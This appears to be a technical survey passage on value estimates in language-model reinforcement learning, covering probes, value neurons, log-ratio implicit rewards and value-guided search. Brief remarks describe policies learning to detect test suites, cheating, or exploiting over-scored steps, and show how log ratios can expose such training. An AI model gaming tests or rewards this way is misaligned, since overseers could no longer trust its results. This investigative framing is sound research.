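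However, the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received activations and entropies from a finished answer. A separate test on mathematics with Qwen3-4B shows how much this helped:

| Input to the probe | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length only | 0.251 | 0.49 |
| Prompt activations only | 0.234 | 0.57 |
| Entropy only | 0.152 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning activations only | 0.132 | 0.82 |
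| All activations and entropies | 0.123 | 0.83 |

In the main comparison, the critic for the same policy had a correlation of 0.68 and an error of 0.262 on a mathematics dataset. The two tests aren't exactly matched, since the full probe's correlation was 0.87 in one and 0.83 in the other. Still, when the probe, like the critic, had only the prompt, its error was slightly lower than the critic's, but its correlation was lower too. Most of the full probe's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra answer. A fairer comparison would also give the critic another answer to the same prompt.

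The probe did almost equally well with activations from every layer tested, with a correlation of 0.81 at layer 1 and between 0.81 and 0.83 at the others. This doesn't show that every layer represents value, because the probe always received the entropies as well, and with the entropies but no hidden states it still reaches 0.78.

### What the probe did for training

Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, including mathematics, code, science and logic. Every method used the same number of answers per update. The scores below are percentages averaged over 17 benchmarks.

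| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

RLOO is the most informative comparison because it differs from POISE only in the baseline. RLOO uses the other answer's reward, while POISE uses an estimate from that answer's activations. POISE scored 1.7 points higher than RLOO on one model and 1.6 higher on the other. In the comparison with DAPO, group size also differs, and more varied prompts reduce the noise in a mixed-domain batch, as the paper's variance formula predicts.

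POISE's lead over PPO is less than a point on both models, and Choi and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. PPO's critic did receive the answer generated so far in this comparison, but they describe no pretraining for it, and pretraining was the change that mattered most in VAPO. The result supports the more modest claim that a linear probe can match an ordinary critic as a baseline without the memory needed to train a second model.

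### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

POISE takes thousands of coordinates as input, but Xu and colleagues report that a small subset is enough. They call each coordinate of the hidden state a neuron. They trained their probe, a small network with 1,024 units in its middle layer, by temporal-difference learning with full bootstrapping (λ = 0).

Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by the total absolute weight connecting each one to the probe's first layer, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC at the end of the prompt hardly changed even when they removed 99 percent. They call the remaining 1 percent *value neurons*. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, this is about 36.

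The result shows that those coordinates are enough for the prediction, but the others may also hold the information, because a network can store the same information in many places. Refitting the probe to a random 1 percent of coordinates would test this. If it predicted nearly as well, the information would be widespread.

*Dopamine neurons* are named after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Their label is the change in resampled value across one paragraph of an answer. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. On Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a reasoning model, the probe's rank correlation with the true change averaged 0.28 over all layers, and it fell to 0.15 when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. The signal is weak even for large changes, although individual layers may do better than the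 average.

In a few example answers, one coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The researchers rescaled each coordinate by its average and spread over the whole answer, so its value in an early paragraph also depends on later text, which a critic can't access.

The probe was still useful for choosing between continuations. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates and kept the one the probe scored highest. On MATH500, accuracy with this method averaged 72.3 percent across three models, against 66.1 for choosing candidates at random and 67.3 for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. The probe beat the best alternative for each model, which was not always the same method, by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a probe trained on MATH500 reached 94.4 percent, compared with 90.7 for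 random choice.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates the signal

Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of Qwen2.5-7B with those of two models trained from it with verifiable rewards, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero. The SimpleRL-Zoo project used GRPO, so its models had no critic. Judging by its name, PPO-Zero was probably trained with PPO, which normally trains a critic, but Xu and colleagues don't describe how either model was trained.

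Overlap here is the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in either. With 1 percent of coordinates selected in layers 2 to 4, the two trained models, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, had an overlap of 0.236, which means they shared about 38 percent of their value neurons. Chance would give 0.005. But the base model's overlap with each of them was higher, at 0.283 with SimpleRL-Zoo and 0.290 with PPO-Zero. So neither reinforcement learning nor a critic can be the main reason the two trained models share value neurons.

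The overlap concerns only positions, so it would not show whether reinforcement learning made the signal more accurate without changing them. It would also help to know how much two probes for the same model overlap when trained on different samples of answers. If that overlap were also about 0.3, the three models would be as similar as the method can detect. Xu and colleagues list the probes' stability as an open question.

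Choi and colleagues' results also suggest that a probe can work on a policy that has had no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek produced the two R1-Distill models by training them to imitate R1's answers, and the probe's average correlations on them were 0.69 and 0.77. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, though, so some effects of that training may have carried over to the distilled models.

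Ordinary text prediction may be enough to explain such a signal. Written solutions include false starts, corrections and remarks about difficulty, and a model could predict these features better by tracking how the solution is going. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) reports signals resembling prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it worked through reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. Those signals concern rewards in the prompted task, not whether the model's own answer will pass a checker.

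### The value-gradient hypothesis

Reinforcement learning might add value information to a policy even without a critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training update already carries some value information. The paper focuses on the value gradient, meaning how expected reward would change with a small change in the policy's internal state.

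Their argument starts with an idealized policy in which every step varies smoothly, so that calculus can trace the final reward $R$ back to any earlier state $s_t$. Averaged over everything that could happen after that state, the derivative of the reward is the value gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_t}\,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] = \frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial s}.$$

A language model breaks this chain each time it samples a token, because a token can't change by a small amount. But attention also connects later positions directly to earlier activations, so part of the signal can bypass the sampled tokens. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the part lost at one token by

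$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log N}},$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that token, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $C$ depends on the sizes of the token embeddings. The bound is small when the next token is almost certain. It is loosest where the policy has several real options, and those choices may well decide whether the answer succeeds.

One step needs repair. Asadulaev and colleagues trace the signal between final-layer activations at different positions. In a standard transformer, the final layer's output at one position doesn't feed into any other position, so the connections they need start from earlier layers. For an activation $h$ in an earlier layer at position $t$, the REINFORCE identity gives a similar result directly, with $h$ in place of the model's parameters:

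$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial h} = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\partial}{\partial h}\log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right].$$

The average is over the ways the policy could continue from that prefix, and $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on the continuation. Apart from clipping and rescaling, an update with a group baseline computes the quantity in brackets for every sampled answer. The backward pass therefore contains a noisy estimate of the value gradient, and this version doesn't require smooth sampling.

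This helps to explain how a policy can learn without a critic, but it doesn't imply that the finished policy represents value in its activations. The gradient is a slope, and the training program can compute it only after the reward is available. A probe has to estimate the level of the value from activations that the policy computed before the outcome was known. Training could improve the policy's choices without producing activations that contain this information.

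Xu and colleagues offer two other reasons to expect one, as motivation rather than proof. In an idealized setting, an optimal policy's token probabilities are linked to value. The superposition hypothesis also predicts that networks tend to reserve dedicated coordinates for features that are common and important in training.

### Information the policy contains and information it uses

A successful probe shows that a researcher can compute a value estimate from the activations, but the policy itself may never compute it. Suppose one coordinate reflects the length of a question and another reflects whether it involves geometry. A probe can combine them into a good forecast of success, even if no later layer combines them that way or responds to the result. This doesn't matter for POISE, because the training program, not the policy, uses the forecast.

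*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that to show a model uses such information, researchers must change the activations that encode it. The simplest way is ablation, in which they disable some neurons and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo to zero. They compared this with zeroing the same share of coordinates selected in four other ways, which were at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of their weights, and by Wanda, a method for finding unimportant weights to remove. The unmodified model scored 75.2 percent on MATH500.

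| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but it is less clear that this is because they carry value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) separates two ways in which ablation can reduce performance: it removes the information a neuron carried, and it can push the rest of the network into a state unlike any that arose in training. The second effect should grow with the distance between the replacement and the neuron's usual activation, so zero is a poor replacement for a neuron whose activation is normally large.

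A few large coordinates can affect all the others because Qwen's layers divide the hidden state by its overall size before using it. If the zeroed coordinates had accounted for 90 percent of the squared size, every remaining coordinate would become about 3.2 times larger after the division. Accuracy could therefore collapse even if the zeroed coordinates had nothing to do with value.

Xu and colleagues tested this possibility in layer 2. They zeroed coordinates chosen by four methods for finding unusually large or influential components, which lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for value neurons. Size alone is therefore a less likely explanation in layer 2. They report no such test for layer 5, where accuracy fell to 1.2 percent, or for layer 3, where zeroing the coordinates selected by Wanda also lowered accuracy by 27 points.

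They also found that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 had little effect on two tests of factual recall, raising one score by 3.6 points and lowering the other by 3.0. They suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. But general damage to the model could also produce this result, because recall answers are usually short and errors add up over a long solution. If the damage gave each token a 0.2 percent chance of ruining the answer, it would leave 99 percent of five-token answers intact but only 45 percent of 400-token answers.

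Another experiment zeroed the top 20 percent of value neurons in earlier layers, which changed the pattern of peaks and dips in the layer-5 dopamine neuron. Zeroing a random 20 percent barely affected the pattern. Since zeroing only 1 percent can disable the model, the result is weak evidence of a special connection between the two kinds of neuron.

Xu and colleagues call the interventions causal evidence in their abstract but preliminary in the body of the paper. They say that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have large activations, and that they haven't tested models above 32 billion parameters. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but don't report its results.

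Smaller interventions would be more informative. A researcher could replace the value neurons' activations with those from a prompt of different difficulty, which would keep each activation within its normal range. If the policy uses these activations as a forecast, it should still write competent mathematics, but it might check its work more often or abandon an approach sooner. Changing other neurons by the same amount would show whether the effect was specific to the value neurons. Because one neuron can carry information about several things, the researcher would also have to check that the change altered little besides the forecast. Xu and colleagues propose steering the value neurons as a next step and measuring the effect on both the probe's predictions and the model's performance.

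## Inferring advantages from token probabilities

Unlike a probe, comparing the trained policy with the model it started from requires no labelled answers or fitting step. The researcher runs both models on the same text and records the probability each assigns to every token. If training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 after some prefix, it favoured that token there. If the policy was trained to its optimum under a drift penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained probability to the starting one equals the token's advantage divided by the strength of the penalty.

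### Deriving the identity

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The policy $\pi$ maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the sum of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the tokens it writes. *DemoPSD* (2026) writes GRPO's penalty in this form, and the human-feedback runs described earlier used the same penalty.

At a prefix $s$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the best total the policy can expect after token $a$, counting the reward and all later penalties. The policy then has to choose probabilities that maximize

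$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right].$$

To find them, define

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

The definition of $V$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Solving the second equation for $Q$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$V(s) - \beta\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}.$$

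The remaining sum is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, $V(s)$ is the most it can achieve from $s$, and taking logarithms gives the identity:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this for language models in *From r to Q*, and *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had worked out closely related token-level values for earlier sequence models. The value here differs from the one a critic learns because it is the optimal policy's value, not the current policy's, and it subtracts the drift penalty.

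### An example with two possible tokens

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow a prefix, and $\beta = 0.25$. The starting model gives B the higher probability, but A leads to a better result.

| | Token A | Token B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability in the starting model | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Expected total after the token, $Q$ | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| Probability in the optimal policy | 0.649 | 0.351 |
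| Log ratio | +1.177 | −0.823 |
| Log ratio × 0.25 | +0.294 | −0.206 |

The formula for $V$ gives 0.456, and the last row is indeed 0.750 − 0.456 and 0.250 − 0.456.

If the prompt were easier, so that the totals after A and B each rose by 0.2, to 0.95 and 0.45, $V$ would also rise by 0.2, to 0.656. Every other row of the table except $Q$ would stay the same. We can therefore infer from the probabilities that A is better than B by 0.5, but not whether the policy is doing well or badly. The raw scores (logits) that a model converts into probabilities don't help either, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

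This weakens one argument for expecting a policy's activations to encode value. Xu and colleagues motivate their probes with a version of the same identity, but an optimal policy can produce the right probabilities without computing $V$.

If the only reward comes at the end, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the next prefix, so the advantages of the first $t$ tokens sum to $V(s_t) - V(s_0)$, and those of the whole answer sum to $R - V(s_0)$. If the policy is optimal, one answer with a known reward is therefore enough to compute the missing constant, $V(s_0) = R - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where the ratio is taken over the whole answer. A second answer tests whether the policy is optimal, because the result must be the same for every answer to the prompt.

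### How current training breaks the conditions

The identity needs a policy near its optimum, a penalty above zero and the right starting model.

A trained policy may be further from the optimum than it seems. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is a factor of about 485 million, so the policy would practically never fail on a prompt that the starting model sometimes solved. Suppose training instead raised the success rate from 37.5 to 75 percent. The odds rose from 0.6 to 3, a factor of 5, which would be optimal at $\beta = 0.62$. Multiplying the log ratios by the 0.05 used in training would therefore understate the advantages by a factor of about 12. Even 0.62 gives only an average scale for that prompt, because a partly trained policy may not have changed every token's log probability in proportion to its advantage.

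Many recipes have no penalty. *SPS* (2026) and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) state the GRPO objective without one, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained without one. Others, including *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), keep the penalty and measure drift from the base model. With $\beta = 0$, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best tokens, even if they are only slightly better, so the ratio no longer reflects the size of an advantage. A run that stops before reaching that policy still has finite ratios, but they also depend on the learning rate, the number of updates and how often each token was sampled.

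Even with a KL penalty, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the same log ratio correspond to different advantages on different prompts. The division rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the penalty's effective strength for a prompt is $\beta$ times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards.

The starting model may be a moving target as well. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains in rounds and keeps each round's policy close to the previous one, not to the original model. If every round reached its optimum, the identity would hold for each, and adding the rounds would give

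$$\log\frac{\pi_K(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k(s,a).$$

This is still informative, but it adds up advantages under different policies. A more ordinary problem is that a developer may publish the base model and the final policy but not the intermediate model trained to imitate worked solutions. The ratio then mixes the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

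None of these failures produces a warning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward, so the log ratio can always be read as a set of advantages, but they may be advantages for a different reward from the one the developers used.

### Networks trained so that the ratio is the reward

Most of the evidence comes from networks whose training loss contains the ratio. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, by minimizing

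$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss from the first section, with the log ratio in place of the score. Researchers call a log ratio used this way an implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B this way on summaries of Reddit posts, then coloured each token of a summary by its log ratio. In one example, a job applicant had asked for 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000. The researchers changed the offer in the summary to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the colouring, which changed little elsewhere, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. They call the evidence qualitative, and a few coloured summaries can't show how often the ratio misses an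 error.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a larger scale. They sampled eight answers to each of 33,000 maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled them correct or incorrect, and trained copies of the same model with $\beta = 0.05$ and four different losses. Three models of different strength then wrote 4, 16 or 64 new answers per problem. Each trained copy scored the steps of these answers by their log ratios and selected the answer whose worst step scored highest.

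| Scorer | Average accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| No scorer, one answer per problem | 39.1 |
| Probabilities from the untrained Llama model | 45.8 |
| Step scorer trained on resampled values (Math-Shepherd method) | 47.8 |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Log ratio, DPO loss | 50.4 |

The cross-entropy version needed about 1/39 as much computation as the Math-Shepherd method, which has to resample from every step. But the untrained model's probabilities account for 6.7 of the 11.3 points that the best scorer gained. Yuan, Li and colleagues also found that the DPO scorer was just as accurate when they dropped the starting model and used only the scorer's own probabilities. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the ratio itself measures advantages.

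Their theory concerns the running sum of log ratios, which they describe as the exact expected reward at each step. Their formula is an exponential average over the starting model's continuations:

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right],$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the finished answer. This holds for any two language models, trained or not, because it follows from the rules of probability. It is also very different from a mean. If the starting model earned 1 from some prefix once in 100 attempts and 0 otherwise, the exponential average at $\beta = 0.05$ would be 0.77. At one success in two it would be 0.97. So with a small $\beta$ the result mostly indicates whether success is possible. Yuan, Li and colleagues see an advantage in this, since a few samples often miss the rare correct solution to a hard problem. For predicting how often the policy will succeed, 0.01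 is the right answer and 0.77 is badly wrong.

### Good scorers that are poor policies

The networks whose ratios better reflected the reward were worse policies, although the identity implies they should be better ones. When solving MATH500 problems directly, the original Llama model scored 45.2 percent, the DPO version 25.8 and the cross-entropy version 28.6. The only version that improved on the original, at 46.6, was the worst of the four as a scorer.

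Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a network's log ratios can separate correct from incorrect answers even if the network remains almost unable to produce a correct one. In their experiment, they trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Its log ratios were higher for the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, yet it generated no valid routes. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers' log ratios, so training can reduce it by making the wrong answer much less likely and the right one slightly less likely. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either answer.

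Razin and colleagues also found that the ratio is sensitive to wording. They trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters both as implicit reward models and as ordinary ones, which compute a score from the final hidden state. The ordinary models were more robust when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, while the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' weakness on reworded answers to their dependence on the specific tokens in an answer. Raising the implicit reward of one phrasing may leave that of a synonymous one unchanged, or lower it. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already reported that DPO's implicit reward generalizes less well than a separate reward model.

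### Implicit rewards during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, a method that uses log ratios as token-level rewards. The ratios compare a reward model, not the policy, with the frozen starting model. The reward model begins as a copy of the starting model and trains after each batch on the policy's answers and the checker's verdicts. PRIME then uses the updated model's log ratios to reward each token and combines these rewards with the outcome reward. It applies no drift penalty to the policy.

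On seven maths and coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 percent after 240 steps, compared with 36.9 percent for RLOO with outcome rewards only. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40 percent of the steps. Each step took about 28 percent longer by the paper's timings, so training was about twice as fast overall. A reward model that had trained on 500,000 extra examples but was not updated during the run became steadily worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

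Cui and colleagues also tried the running sum of log ratios as a baseline, in place of a critic's value. This worked much less well than using the ratios as rewards. One likely reason is that the sum starts at zero for every prompt, so it leaves out $V(s_0)$, the part of the value that separates easy prompts from hard ones and provides most of the benefit of a group-mean baseline.

The gain doesn't prove that the individual token rewards were accurate, because the reward model's accuracy was measured on whole answers. Step-level rewards also don't always help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison in which three methods finished below plain GRPO and a fourth left the policy worse than before training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a further objection from the developers of a method called PURE, which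 is that adding up imperfect rewards over many steps also adds up their errors, and the policy can learn to exploit steps that score too high.

Later work changes what the ratio compares. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each of an agent's actions as a whole and replaces the starting model with the previous version of the policy. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation, partly because token-level implicit rewards often generalize poorly. It trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and checks how well the implicit rewards rank conversations by outcome. This comes close to testing the ratio under GRPO, but the ratio again comes from a reward model.

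A researcher could test a GRPO policy's own log ratios by picking tokens from its answers, estimating the value before and after each one by resampling, and correlating the change in value with the token's log ratio. Resampling measures the current policy's values, so a weak correlation could mean either that training was far from its optimum or that these values differ from the kind implied by the log ratios. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would help separate these explanations.

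### What an investigator can learn from the ratio

The ratio is most useful for behaviour that is too rare to sample. Suppose training raised the probability of a line that detects the test suite from one in a million to one in a thousand. A few dozen sampled programs would probably not contain the line, but its log ratio of 6.9 would be easy to see. The investigator has to write the line, and should try several phrasings because Razin and colleagues found sensitivity to wording.

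The log ratio can't be negative on average over text that the trained policy wrote, because that average is a KL divergence. It can't be positive on average over the starting model's text, where the average is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so a mildly negative log ratio in that text isn't evidence of a mistake. A policy can also show a behaviour often even when the log ratio is near zero. For example, if the starting model already cheated half the time and training didn't change that, the log ratio for cheating is zero.

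Even a large, reliable ratio doesn't explain why training favoured a token. Rafailov and colleagues show that many rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Adding 0.3 to the reward for writing "Let me check" and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for the next token would change no probabilities, so we can't tell from the ratio whether the reward was for the words or for what followed them. The training algorithm can also favour tokens for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so words that prolong an answer may gain probability even if they never help to solve a problem.

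## Using value estimates to guide search and find errors

A value estimate can be useful even if it doesn't explain how the policy works internally. While the policy is generating an answer, a program can use the estimates to keep promising partial answers and drop the rest. Afterwards, a researcher can look for errors at the point where the value fell. The estimates can come from a saved critic, a fitted value model or resampling.

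### Voting, scoring and searching

Suppose a developer has enough compute for the policy to generate $N$ separate answers to each question. The simplest method is majority voting, which returns the most common result and needs no value estimates.

A second option is to score the finished answers. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, while weighted voting adds up the scores of matching answers and returns the one with the highest total. If three answers are 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two are 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9, majority voting returns 12, but weighted voting returns 15 because its scores total 1.7, compared with 0.6 for 12.

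Value-guided search also scores answers before they are finished, so it can change what the policy writes. Wang and colleagues built such a search around their value model for the 1.5B policy:

1. The policy writes $N$ opening blocks of 4,096 tokens each.
2. The value model estimates the chance of success from the end of each block.
3. The program keeps the $N/2$ partial answers with the highest values.
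4. The policy writes two different next blocks for each of these, which brings the number back to $N$.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answers are finished, and a weighted vote picks the result.

Each round generates $N$ blocks, so the search takes about as much computation as generating $N$ separate answers. An answer has at most four blocks, and running the value model at the end of each block adds 0.024 percent to the computation. Partial answers that share an opening tend to be similar, so with a large compute budget the program runs several smaller searches in parallel.

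### What search added at equal cost

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on 120 questions from four mathematics competitions, with 256 answers' worth of generation per question.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 19.4 |
| Majority voting | 39.7 |
| Weighted voting with the value model | 43.2 |
| Value-guided search, then weighted voting | 45.7 |
| At least one of 256 answers correct | 63.9 |

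(The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the 45.7 percent, but the results table gives 256.)

Majority voting accounts for most of the improvement over a single answer. Scoring finished answers adds 3.5 points, and searching adds another 2.5, or three questions out of 120. The choice of blocks seems to matter, because a version that kept blocks at random, with the same final vote, did worse at every budget shown. But search gave no comparable benefit when the program returned the highest-scoring answer instead of taking a vote.

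Some of the gain may come from avoiding answers that never finish. Up to half of the policy's ordinary answers hit the length limit, and the value model had learned to recognize that outcome. Guided answers were 12 percent shorter on average.

### Teaching the policy to grade its own answers

A developer who trains without a critic can still get a scorer from the same run. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, reuse the answers that the policy writes during training, each of which the checker has already marked. The policy learns from them as usual, but it also learns to say whether each solution is correct. The combined objective is

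$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}},$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}}$ rewards a high probability of "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after a wrong one. (This $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second task and has nothing to do with bootstrapping.) In use, the probability of "Yes" is the answer's score in a weighted vote.

With 512 answers per question, the method was about 4 percent more accurate on MATH500 than a policy that was not trained to grade but was prompted to grade its own answers. The method needed up to 32 times fewer answers to reach the same accuracy. The number of answers is a fair measure of compute here because both policies graded their own answers.

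However, training a policy to grade better can make it worse at solving problems. In GRPO runs, raising $\lambda$ increased grading accuracy from about 50 percent, which is chance on the balanced test set, to about 80 percent, but problem-solving accuracy fell from about 54 to 35 percent. A leave-one-out baseline gave a much better balance between the two, with problem-solving accuracy highest at about $\lambda = 1$.

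The scores apply only to finished answers, so they can't guide a search block by block. A critic can score both partial and finished answers, and Sareen and colleagues trained one with PPO for comparison. It worked as a grader, but less well than their method. Averaging its outputs over the whole solution ranked answers better than using its last output. This is surprising, because only the last output is based on the whole solution. Averaging may have helped because the individual outputs were noisy.

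### Decoding with the critic saved from PPO

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used saved critics to choose text token by token. Their method, PPO-MCTS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. Before it writes a token, it explores possible continuations in repeated rounds:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, the program follows branches it has already explored until it reaches a new one. At each fork it takes the token with the highest
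$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s')},$$
where $Q$ is the current estimate of the token's value, $\pi$ the policy's probability for it, and $n$ the number of visits to the text before ($s$) and after ($s'$) the token. The constant $c$ sets how much the program explores.
2. **Expand.** It adds the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** The critic estimates the value of the text at that point.
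4. **Back up.** The program updates the averages and visit counts along the path it took.

After 50 rounds, the program chooses the next token based on how often it visited each one. To be visited often, a token needs both a fairly high probability under the policy and fairly high value estimates from the critic, which evaluates many points a few tokens ahead.

When the policy had to continue a negative text in a positive tone, ordinary sampling succeeded 52 percent of the time and PPO-MCTS 87 percent. On the reverse task, success rose from 65 to 91 percent. The gain on chatbot conversations was much smaller, with the average reward rising from 1.72 to 1.75.

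The comparison at similar compute is less convincing. The paper roughly estimates that 50 rounds per token make generation 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared PPO-MCTS with sampling 50 texts and using the critic to choose one, which succeeded only 51 and 66 percent of the time, about the same as choosing at random. A scorer that could recognize a positive text should have done far better, because 50 samples would usually include several successes. The critic may have been poor at comparing finished texts, which PPO never trains it to do. Choosing with the task's own reward function would have been a harder test for PPO-MCTS.

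Two further tests on the chatbot task show what the tree search and the critic each contributed. When the reward model replaced the critic in the search, the average reward was 1.70, slightly below ordinary sampling. When the program chose among the policy's most likely tokens by the critic's value alone, without a tree, the reward fell to 0.89. The critic helped only when combined with the policy's probabilities and a search that averaged over the critic's errors.

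### Choosing an agent's next action

Search is harder for agents, because trying another continuation may require undoing what the agent has already done. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing among actions before running any of them. At each turn the agent proposes four or eight actions, an ordinary language model not trained to predict value picks one, and the agent executes only that one. Zainullina and colleagues (2025) earlier used a trained critic for the same purpose in software engineering.

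On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, choosing among eight actions raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B from 47.5 to 55.2 percent. The success rate of a stronger agent, K2-Horizon-375B, rose from 73.3 percent to 77.9 percent with four actions and to 76.7 percent with eight. Choosing between only two made little difference. Agents also took 40 to 50 percent fewer turns, partly because the second model rejected commands that had already failed.

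In these results, the guided agents generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as unguided ones, and the paper doesn't test how well several complete attempts using the same number of tokens would have done. The models that made the choices were also stronger than the agents they guided. In public evaluations, these stronger models solve more than 80 percent of the tasks on their own, so a developer could use one of them as the agent.

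### How search goes wrong

A search picks the partial answers with the highest estimates, so it also picks the estimates that are too high. Suppose eight partial answers all have a true value of 0.40, and the value model's errors are typically 0.2, about the error of the generative critic described earlier. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, the highest of the eight estimates averages 0.68, even though the chosen answer's true value is still 0.40. With 50 partial answers, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

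Random errors like these only waste effort, but systematic errors can make the answers worse. If the value model badly overrates a kind of text that the policy writes once in 100 attempts, that text has an 8 percent chance of appearing among eight candidates and a 92 percent chance among 256. A larger search is therefore more likely to find the overrated text and select it.

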